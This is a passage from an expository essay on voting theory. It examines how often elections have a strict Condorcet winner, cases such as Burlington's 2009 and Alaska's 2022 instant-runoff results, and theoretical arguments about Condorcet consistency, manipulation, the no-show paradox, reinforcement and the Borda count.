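| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 100% | 6 candidates, 48,475 voters |

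More than a quarter of the online polls have no strict winner, compared with 16 of the 1,936 other elections. Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles in the polls, but both should be more common there because the polls have few voters and many options. Ties probably account for a good part of the difference. Nine options make 36 pairwise contests, and if 32 voters decided each contest by tossing coins, each would have a 14% chance of ending in a tie.

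The two American exceptions are cycles. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, Arab would have beaten everyone. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The margins are narrow, but none of these contests is a tie.

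For two of the fourteen Scottish exceptions, a Glasgow ward in 2017 and a North Ayrshire ward in 2012, Todd and Volić report a tie under maximin and list no winner for ranked pairs or Schulze's rule. A draw between two undefeated candidates would produce this pattern, but two equally bad defeats within a cycle could also cause the maximin tie. If two undefeated candidates did draw, these are the only two of the 1,936 elections in which Fishburn's principle could have mattered.

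The widest evidence on national elections comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which used surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, with 424,413 respondents in all. Respondents had rated the parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties. They then drew 10,000 random resamples from each survey to see whether the result depended on who happened to be surveyed.

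They found one cycle, in Peru's presidential election of 2011, and it vanished when they weighted respondents to match how the country had voted. They argue that cycles are rare because most people judge parties roughly by ideological distance. This can prevent cycles even if some voters judge parties differently. In the Netherlands in 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 below both a party to its left and one to its right, so about 80% had single-peaked preferences among the three.

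The January 2025 version, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, distinguishes strict winners from undefeated candidates and finds a strict winner in all but two of the 253 elections. One of the two must be Peru. The other is presumably a tie at the top, in a survey of a couple of thousand people rather than an electorate of millions.

This figure depends heavily on how one counts indifferent voters. Barbaro and Kurella mention a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found an undefeated party every time but usually no strict winner. A different standard for winning a contest could explain this. In the Dutch survey, 342 respondents preferred D66 to the conservative VVD, 327 preferred the VVD, and 269 had no preference. D66 wins if we compare 342 with 327, but 342 is less than half of the 938 respondents. If a win requires the support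 of more than half of all voters, many narrow wins become draws, and even large electorates often have an undefeated party that has not beaten every other party.

### How often the strict winner loses

Most public elections use rules that are not Condorcet-consistent, so a strict winner can lose. In the Mainz data, the strict winner came first in 79% of the presidential elections. The most striking failure was in Mexico in 2000, when Vicente Fox won the presidency although he lost to every rival head to head in the survey. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, who beat every rival in the survey, came third in the election.

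In parliamentary elections, the party that beat all others was the largest party in 68% of cases under plurality voting, 61% under proportional representation and 82% under mixed systems. These figures matter less because these elections choose a whole parliament. The party that beat all others joined the government in about 90% of cases or more. It is also less certain which party is the strict winner than whether there is one. In the survey of Germany's 2013 election, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 to 772, and the result flipped in about a quarter of the resamples.

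Actual ranked ballots avoid the problems of surveys. Most of the American elections in Todd and Volić's collection used instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. It counts first choices, eliminates the candidate with the fewest, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. A strict winner who reaches the last two always wins, because the last round is a head-to-head contest, but a strict winner can be eliminated earlier for lack of first choices. Todd and Volić examine two elections in which this happened.

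### Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in 2022

In March 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting. The main candidates were the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. Wright had the most first choices. After two weaker candidates were eliminated, Wright had about 3,300 votes, Kiss 3,000 and Montroll 2,600, so Montroll was eliminated next. Kiss then beat Wright in the last round.

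In August 2022, Alaska used the method for the first time, in a special election for its US House seat. The Democrat Mary Peltola led on first choices, ahead of two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich came last and was eliminated. Enough of his supporters had ranked Peltola second, or ranked nobody else, for her to beat Palin.

The published ballots also show how many voters preferred each candidate in head-to-head contests that never took place. The counts here are rounded and leave out voters who ranked neither candidate.

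| Election | Contest | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington | Montroll against Kiss | 4,100–3,500 |
| Burlington | Montroll against Wright | 4,600–3,700 |
| Burlington | Kiss against Wright | 4,300–4,100 |
| Alaska | Begich against Peltola | 88,000–79,000 |
| Alaska | Begich against Palin | 101,000–64,000 |
| Alaska | Peltola against Palin | 91,000–86,000 |

Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska each beat every other candidate head to head but lost the election. In Burlington, Kiss won under the instant runoff, Wright would have won under plurality voting, and Montroll would have won under any Condorcet-consistent rule. In Alaska, Peltola won under the instant runoff and would also have won under plurality voting.

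No contest in the table is close to a tie. Every Condorcet-consistent rule, including Dodgson's, Copeland's and Black's, would have elected Montroll and Begich, whether or not it obeys Fishburn's principle.

Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting in 2010, then voted to restore it for the city council in 2021 and for the mayor in 2023. Alaska has kept the system its voters approved in 2020. A repeal measure failed narrowly in 2024, and voters rejected another in November 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). In the unofficial count of 13 November, repeal lost by 53.5% to 46.5% (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The complaints Percival describes were about confusing ballots and political gamesmanship, in a year when two men named Dan Sullivan were on the Senate ballot.

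Both places therefore returned to, or kept, a method that can again fail to elect a strict winner. This can happen only when nobody has a majority of first choices, because a candidate with a majority beats every rival and wins under both the instant runoff and plurality voting. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won Alaska's race for governor in 2026, had such a majority, with 50.8% of first choices in the same count.

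### Committees and public elections

A prize jury of four or a hiring committee of six has good reason to check how its rule treats ties. On the equal-tallies model, a third or more of its three-candidate decisions would have undefeated candidates but no strict winner, and rules that agree in every large election would then give different results. An odd number of members solves the problem only if everyone votes and ranks all the candidates without ties. A chair's casting vote also works, but it lets the chair decide whenever the members are evenly split. A committee choosing an amount of money or a date should expect ties even more often, and may prefer to agree in advance to choose, for example, the midpoint of the undefeated options.

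A city or state has little reason to worry about the strict principle. If it is deciding whether to adopt a Condorcet-consistent rule, it should look at elections like Burlington's, where thousands of people voted, no two candidates tied, and the candidate who beat each of the others head-to-head still lost. Organisations with around a hundred voters, such as the Berlin Pirates, may need to consider both the strict principle and the ordinary Condorcet principle.

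## Should a strict Condorcet winner always win?

Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska lost although each beat every rival head to head. Whether those results were mistakes depends on whether Condorcet consistency is a good requirement. Felsenthal lists the failure to elect a strict Condorcet winner among the six best-known simple voting paradoxes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, theorists still disagree. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams would elect the strict winner, while Donald Saari and Michael Dummett would elect the candidate with the highest Borda score.

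### Majorities and spoilers

The stability argument is strongest for strict winners, because if anyone else were elected, a majority would prefer to replace them with the strict winner. Groups do live with unstable results in a majority cycle, where some majority would replace any possible winner, but that is no reason to accept an unstable result when a stable one is available.

A strict winner *x* also remains the strict winner when a candidate whom *x* beats enters or leaves, because whether *x* beats a rival depends only on how voters rank those two. Under the Borda count, the entry or exit of a losing candidate can change the winner. *Elections and Strategic Voting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2019) gives an example in which 45 of every 100 voters have the ballot XZY and 55 have YXZ. X wins with 145 points to Y's 110 and Z's 45. If Z withdraws, Y wins by 55 to 45, even though every voter ranks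 Z below X.

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) generalize from cases like this to a principle they call Majority Defeat. A candidate should lose only if some rival defeats them, and one candidate can defeat another only if a majority prefers the first to the second. They think Florida's 2000 presidential election violated this principle. George W. Bush won the most votes, but most of Ralph Nader's supporters probably preferred Al Gore to Bush, so a majority would have favored Gore over each of the other two.

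Under Majority Defeat a strict winner cannot lose. The principle is a little weaker than Condorcet consistency because it does not require everyone else to lose. A rule that always elected every candidate would satisfy it. Not every majority preference can count as a defeat, because a cycle would then leave no winner. Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, finds the win or wins with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards them and treats the remaining wins as defeats. Nobody beats a strict winner, so a strict winner is in no cycle, keeps all their wins and is elected alone.

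Some people object that a strict winner may be a candidate whom nobody considers good. *Condorcet Voting*, by Edward Foley and Eric Maskin in the Democracy Reform Primer Series, has an example that illustrates this worry, though they use it to argue for Condorcet voting. They guess that if the retiring Republican Rob Portman had stood as an independent in Ohio's 2022 Senate race, he would have had 16% of first choices, against 46% for J. D. Vance and 38% for Tim Ryan, but would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40. Foley and Maskin regard this as a compromise between two poles. Critics can object that 84% of voters wanted someone else, but neither Vance nor Ryan had a majority of first choices either, and a majority would have chosen Portman over each of them. Foley and Maskin also expect more such candidates to stand if they had a chance of winning, which is harder to assess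 because very few political elections have used Condorcet voting.

### Dasgupta and Maskin's characterization

Dasgupta and Maskin argue from a list of axioms. They assume a very large electorate, and use "majority rule" for the rule that elects the candidate who beats every rival head to head. Their axioms are:

- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers *x* to *y* and *x* is standing, *y* does not win.
- **Anonymity:** all voters count equally.
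- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all candidates alike.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if *x* wins and some losing candidates drop out, *x* still wins.
- **Decisiveness:** there is a single winner, leaving aside exact ties, which are negligibly rare in a large electorate.
- **Strategy-proofness:** no group of voters can misreport their preferences and get a result that all of them prefer.

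No rule satisfies all the axioms if voters may have any preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore ask which rules satisfy them when voters' rankings all come from some restricted collection, such as the single-peaked rankings on a given line. Majority rule satisfies every axiom if the collection contains no three rankings that could form a cycle. If any rule satisfies the axioms on some collection, it must be majority rule.

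The weak point is the independence axiom, as Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge. Without it, when there are three candidates and none is always first or always last, only majority rule and the Borda count remain. So the theorem will not persuade someone who thinks the contest between *x* and *y* should depend partly on where voters place *z*. It also leaves open what to do when majorities cycle, which is where most problems for Condorcet-consistent rules arise.

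### Openings for coalitions

A second argument from strategy applies to all profiles. Any rule *f* can be modified to elect the strict Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise follow *f*. Black's rule is the Borda count modified in this way. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie prove in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (2016) that, for most familiar rules, this change never makes an election vulnerable to manipulation by a coalition if it was safe before. Green-Armytage reports that he and his co-authors proved the same result independently.

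The theorem needs one assumption about *f*, that any majority can elect any candidate it likes if it knows how everyone else is voting. Plurality voting, the instant runoff and the Borda count all satisfy it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose *f* elects *c* and no coalition can profit by changing its ballots. Then no majority prefers another candidate to *c*, since that majority could have elected its candidate. So nobody except *c* can be a strict winner, and the modified rule elects *c* too.
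2. Suppose some voters who prefer *d* to *c* now change their ballots and make *d* win under the modified rule. Everyone else votes as before, so there is still no majority for *d* over *c* on the new ballots, and *d* is not a strict winner.
3. The modified rule must therefore have elected *d* by using *f*. But then the same change of ballots would have worked under *f* itself, which contradicts the first step.

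For plurality, the instant runoff and the Borda count, the change also removes some opportunities for coalitions to manipulate the result. Durand and colleagues call *c* a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two rivals, more than half the voters prefer *c* to both. Suppose some voters want *d* to win instead of *c*. For each other rival, a majority prefers *c* to both *d* and that rival, and the coalition cannot change those ballots, so *c* still beats everyone. No coalition can therefore take the win from *c* under any Condorcet-consistent rule, whereas the three unmodified rules sometimes fail to elect a resistant Condorcet winner.

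Condorcet-consistent rules are not necessarily hard to manipulate. Durand and colleagues point out that several studies find the instant runoff harder to manipulate than most of them. Green-Armytage gives a case with 100 voters: 45 ABC, 10 BAC, 10 BCA and 35 CBA. The instant runoff eliminates B and elects A, and the CBA voters could stop A by ranking B first. The modified rule elects B, the strict Condorcet winner. If the ABC voters then vote ACB, C beats B, which creates a false cycle that the instant runoff resolves in A's favour. Coalitions can manipulate both rules here, in opposite directions, which is consistent with the theorem.

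The result also depends on how we count voters who rank two candidates equally. Durand and colleagues prove it for a strict winner whom more than half of all voters prefer to each rival. They also show that if the winner only needs more supporters than opponents against each rival, the modified instant runoff can be open to manipulation where the ordinary one was not.

### Voters who should have stayed at home

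A powerful objection to always electing a strict Condorcet winner is that a voter can then sometimes get a better result by abstaining than by voting. A rule that never allows this satisfies participation. Points systems satisfy it, because your ballot never gives a candidate more points than it gives to someone you prefer. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule with a single winner violates participation, a failure usually called the no-show paradox.

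Suppose fifteen voters have the ballots 3 ADCB, 3 ADBC, 5 DBCA and 4 BCAD. Four more voters, all with the ballot CABD, may or may not vote.

| Contest | 15 voters | With 4 CABD voters |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B by 3 | A by 1 |
| A against C | C by 3 | C by 7 |
| A against D | A by 5 | A by 9 |
| B against C | B by 9 | B by 5 |
| B against D | D by 7 | D by 3 |
| C against D | D by 7 | D by 3 |

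Without the four voters, maximin elects A, whose worst defeat is by 3 votes. If they vote, A's worst defeat is by 7 and B's is by 3, so B wins. All four prefer A to B, so they would have got a better result by not voting. Schulze's rule elects the same winners in both cases.

No Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid this problem. Suppose a rule always elects one winner and satisfies both conditions. Then *x* cannot win if some *y* beats *x* by more than anyone beats *y*. Suppose *x* does win, and add voters who rank *x* first and *y* second, one at a time, until *y* leads *x* by a single vote. By participation, *x* still wins, because each new voter's favourite was already winning. But each new voter also adds a vote for *y* against every candidate except *x*, so *y* has now overtaken all the candidates who used to beat *y*. That makes *y* a strict Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect *y*,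 which contradicts *x* winning.

With fifteen voters, this excludes three candidates. A beats D by 5 and loses to nobody by more than 3, so D cannot win. In the same way, D excludes B (a winning margin of 7 against a worst loss of 5) and B excludes C (9 against 7), so A must win. With nineteen voters, C excludes A (7 against 5), A excludes D (9 against 7) and B excludes C (5 against 3), so B must win. Adding four voters who prefer A therefore changes the winner from A to B, which violates participation. Extra candidates make no difference if every voter ranks them last. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024), the theorem holds for electorates of twelve or more voters but not for smaller ones.

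### Why three candidates are easier

Moulin also proved that maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation when there are only three candidates.

- If the newcomer ranks A first, A gains a vote in both contests. A's worst margin improves by one and nobody else's can improve by more, so A still wins.
- If the newcomer ranks A second, the candidate in last place loses ground in both contests, so that candidate's worst margin falls by one. A's falls by at most one. The last-placed candidate therefore can't overtake A, and if the winner changes, it changes to the newcomer's favourite.
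- If the newcomer ranks A last, no change of winner can disappoint them.

The second step fails when there is a fourth candidate. B's worst result was against D, and the CABD voters rank B above D, so their ballots improve B's worst margin while worsening A's.

Brandt and colleagues prove something close to the converse. They allow ties and assume that each voter judges a tied result by their favorite among the winners. With three candidates, a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose its winners from among maximin's if it satisfies participation in this sense and gives the same result when every ballot is doubled. Maximin and Nanson's original rule both meet these conditions.

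Choosing from maximin's winners is not enough, though. With three candidates, the version of Nanson's rule that removes only below-average candidates does this, yet a candidate can still go from winning to losing when a voter who ranks them first is added. On the ballots 2 ACB, 2 BAC and 2 CBA, all three candidates have the same Borda score and tie. If one voter with the ballot CAB is added, the rule removes B and then elects A, who beats C by 4 to 3.

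Defenders can point out that the rules in use have the same fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with eleven voters: 4 ABC, 3 BCA, 1 CAB and 3 CBA. The instant runoff eliminates B and elects C. If two of the ABC voters stay at home, it eliminates A instead and elects B, whom they prefer to C. B is the strict Condorcet winner with or without those two voters, so a Condorcet-consistent rule would elect B either way, and they would lose nothing by voting. This is a good reply to supporters of the instant runoff, but it doesn't answer supporters of the Borda count.

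### Districts that agree

Reinforcement concerns whole groups of voters. If two separate districts use the same rule and have some winners in common, then the winners in the combined electorate should be exactly those common winners. Every Condorcet-consistent rule breaks this condition too, and nine ballots are enough to show it:

| | Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
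| District 1 | 2 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| District 2 | 1 ABC, 2 BAC | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Together | all nine | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

District 1 has a perfect cycle, and B is the strict winner in District 2. Suppose the rule includes B among the winners in District 1. Reinforcement then requires B to win the combined election, but A is the strict winner there. If the rule does not elect B in District 1, it elects A or C, and we can rotate the letters in District 2 to produce the same conflict.

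The original theorem, in Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), is about the rules that obey Fishburn's strict principle. If nobody is undefeated among *n* voters, any winner A loses to some candidate B, say by *d* votes. Suppose a second group joins them, in which *n* + *d* voters rank A first and B second, and *n* voters rank B first and A second. A is the only winner in the second group. In the combined electorate, A and B draw with each other and beat everyone else, so the strict principle requires both to win, while reinforcement requires A to be the only winner.

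Young and Levenglick also remark, incorrectly, that these rules satisfy reinforcement as long as somebody is always undefeated. Election 1 helps to show why this is wrong. On the ballots BAC and CBA, the strict principle elects B and C, and on ABC and CAB it elects A and C. Reinforcement would make C the only winner when the four ballots are combined, but every contest is then a 2–2 draw, so the strict principle requires all three candidates to win. Fishburn's principle therefore conflicts with reinforcement even without a cycle.

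Brandt and colleagues found that, with three candidates, every rule that meets ordinary Condorcet consistency must violate reinforcement once there are eight voters. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a very large set of logical conditions. For rules that also treat all voters alike, they have a proof that people can follow. With seven voters, a rule can still satisfy both Condorcet consistency and reinforcement. The one they constructed breaks maximin's ties by an intricate points scheme that favours some candidates over others.

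If the rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, five voters are enough. On the ballots ABC and BAC, the rule cannot elect C. If it did, C would have to remain among the winners after a voter with the ballot CAB joined, although A would then be the strict winner. So A and B, who are in identical positions, both win. On the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, all three candidates win by symmetry. Reinforcement then requires A and B to share the win on all five ballots, although A beats each of the others by 3 to 2.

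A defender can reasonably answer the nine-ballot example by saying that District 1 does not really support B. Its six voters treat A, B and C symmetrically, and four of them prefer A to B. Reinforcement counts only B's place among the winners there and ignores the 4–2 majority for A over B, which decides the combined result. Another response, from Young and Levenglick, is to apply reinforcement to complete rankings rather than winners, a test that Kemeny's rule passes. It ranks District 1 as ABC, BCA or CAB and District 2 as BAC, so the districts share no ranking for the combined result to preserve. But this may not much reassure a public that cares only about who takes office.

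Neither paradox can occur if strict winners exist throughout. If *x* is the strict winner in both districts, *x* also beats everyone in the combined electorate. If *x* is the strict winner before some voters with the same ranking arrive and *y* is the strict winner afterwards, the newcomers must prefer *y* to *x*, so voting got them a better result. A single extra voter can therefore suffer the no-show paradox only if the electorate lacks a strict winner either with that voter or without. Public elections almost always have a strict winner, so both paradoxes should be rare there. They could occur much more often in the online polls that Todd and Volić examined.

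### Ballots in a perfect cycle

Young proved that only points systems satisfy reinforcement among rules that treat all voters equally, treat all candidates equally, and always let a large enough group outweigh a small one. Someone who insists on reinforcement will therefore want to count points. Supporters of the Borda count also argue for counting points because majority comparisons, in their view, throw away information.

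The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with 21 voters: 3 rank the candidates ABCD, 5 ACBD, 7 BDCA and 6 CBDA. C is the strict winner but beats B by only 11 to 10. B and C do equally well against A, but B beats D by 21 to 0, while C beats D by 14 to 7. Borda's method counts all these votes and puts B ahead by 44 points to 38. It seems odd to let a one-vote margin between B and C settle the election and ignore everything else.

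Saari's version of the argument is more subtle. Three voters with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB put each candidate first once, second once and third once. Saari concludes that such a group favours nobody, so its ballots should cancel out. He applies this to an example of Condorcet's own with 81 voters:

| Ballot | All voters | First cycle | Second cycle | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30 | 10 | | 20 |
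| BCA | 10 | 10 | | |
| CAB | 10 | 10 | | |
| ACB | 1 | | 1 | |
| CBA | 1 | | 1 | |
| BAC | 29 | | 1 | 28 |

A is the strict winner, beating B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. If we remove the two balanced groups, 48 voters remain, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Putting the balanced groups back changes the strict winner from B to A. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule can ignore such groups in every election.

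Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, gives the mathematics behind this. Let each ballot give 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, which produces the same order as the usual Borda points. Write *b*(A) for A's total, and let *M* be the sum of the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A. Then

margin of A over B = *M*/3 + (2/3)(*b*(A) − *b*(B)),

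and the same formula holds for B over C and for C over A. The first part is the same for all three contests and measures how strongly the ballots go round in a circle. The second depends only on the Borda scores. In Condorcet's example the margins are 1, 57 and −39, so *M* is 19, while A has 20 points and B has 28. The circular part gives A a lead of 6⅓ votes over B, and the Borda part gives B a lead of 5⅓. A's one-vote victory is what remains.

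The ballots in the larger cycle are balanced among the three candidates but not between A and B, since 20 of the 30 voters prefer A to B. Anyone who still considers the circular part noise should elect B. If C withdraws, however, the same 81 people choose A over B by 41 to 40, and A also wins the Borda count, because with two candidates it is a majority vote. Cancelling the cycles can therefore let a candidate who loses to both of the others by a wide margin decide the election, as C does here by making B the Borda winner.

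The two sides therefore disagree about independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same axiom that separates the two rules in Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem. Saari's symmetry involves all three candidates, so it supports cancelling only if you already think the choice between A and B should take C into account.

### Points systems and Condorcet's jury

No other way of allotting points guarantees that the strict winner wins. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) describes cases in which a candidate beats everyone head to head, but some rival has a higher total under every system that gives more points for a higher place. He showed that, for any number *m* of candidates, as many as *m* − 2 rivals can be ahead of the strict winner in this way.

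A profile Fishburn published in 1984 has only seven voters: 3 ABC, 2 BCA, 1 BAC and 1 CAB. A beats both rivals by 4 to 3. A and B each have three first places, but B has three second places and one last place, while A has two of each. B therefore outscores A whenever second place earns more points than third place. Fishburn's simulations in 1974 suggested that the more extreme forms of such conflicts are exceedingly unlikely in practice. They are still awkward in principle, because an objector cannot blame them on one particular set of points.

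Condorcet trusted majorities because he treated a vote as an attempt to find the right answer, as a jury does. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right about which of two candidates is better, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If voters are better than chance on every pair, the ranking most likely to be correct is the one that agrees with the largest number of head-to-head votes. This is Kemeny's ranking, and a strict Condorcet winner always comes first in it.

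In 1988 Peyton Young pointed out that the candidate at the top of the most probable ranking isn't necessarily the most likely to be best, because a rival might come first in several rankings that are each nearly as probable. If voters judge only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the most likely to be best.

The seven ballots show how this works. They contain 21 head-to-head votes, since each voter compares three pairs. Let *p* be the chance that a voter is right about a pair, let *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and suppose that all rankings were equally likely before the vote. The probability of each ranking is then proportional to *r* raised to the number of votes that agree with it:

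| Ranking | ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that agree | 14 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

ABC is the most probable ranking, but A is not always the most likely to be the best candidate. The chance that A is best is proportional to *r*¹⁴ + *r*⁹, and the chance that B is best is proportional to *r*¹³ + *r*¹². If voters are right 55% of the time, B has a 44% chance of being best and A has a 40% chance. If they are right 70% of the time, A has a 62% chance and B has a 37% chance. Their chances are equal when voters are right about 59% of the time.

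Young's point matters most in small groups of poor judges. If we double the seven ballots, *r*² replaces *r* in the calculation, and A is already ahead when voters are right 55% of the time. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, the same method favours A once voters are right more than about 51.5% of the time, even though A beats B by a single vote. On these assumptions, the ballots in Saari's cycles do carry some information, which usually helps the strict winner.

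The jury argument relies on strong assumptions, however. It assumes that voters judge independently, but those who read the same newspaper or follow the same party don't, and a thousand of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent voters. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it suits a panel deciding which bridge design is safest but is much less useful when voters simply want different things.

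### Strong and weak preferences

When voters want different things, it may matter how much they want them. Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer A to B, while 49 think B is excellent and A would be a disaster. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group gives A 10 and B 9, and the second gives A 0 and B 10. B's total is 949 and A's is 510, but a Condorcet-consistent rule elects A.

With only two candidates, plurality voting, the instant runoff and the Borda count also elect the majority's choice, however strongly the minority feels. The objection about strength of preference therefore applies to majority rule in general, and the Borda count only partly addresses it. Foley and Maskin grant that Borda scores reflect strength of preference to some degree. If C and D also stand, and the ballots are 51 ABCD and 49 BCDA, B wins with 249 points to A's 153. But the number of candidates ranked between A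 and B is a poor measure of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. The same 100 people would elect A if C and D stayed out of the race.

Range voting, which adds up scores like those above, measures strength of preference directly if voters are honest. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 but reports 10 and 1 to help the better one. They prove that any decisive rule under which such tactics never help a voter must ignore everything except the voters' rankings. Green-Armytage adds that if voters exaggerate the difference between the two front-runners as much as they can, range voting becomes much like approval voting, in which each voter accepts or rejects each candidate.

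Points based on rankings are vulnerable too. In an example from Green-Armytage, 40 voters rank the candidates ABC and 60 rank them BAC. B wins the honest Borda count by 160 points to 140. If the 40 voters write ACB instead, B falls to 120 and A wins, although 60% of the electorate ranks B first. No Condorcet-consistent rule allows this, because a candidate whom a majority ranks first is a strict winner however the other voters vote. When no candidate has such a majority, voters can also manipulate Condorcet-consistent rules by ranking a strong rival last, as the false cycle showed.

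Tactical voting does not refute the argument from strength of preference. In the 51–49 example, A's supporters could make A win by 510 to 490 if they gave B a score of 0 instead of 9. But at least 49 of the 51 would have to do this. If three of them scored honestly, B would still win with 517 points. A small, well-organised committee could probably coordinate that many votes. In a large electorate, range voting might protect a minority with strong preferences quite well if a modest share of the majority voted honestly, whereas a Condorcet-consistent rule would not protect that minority at all.
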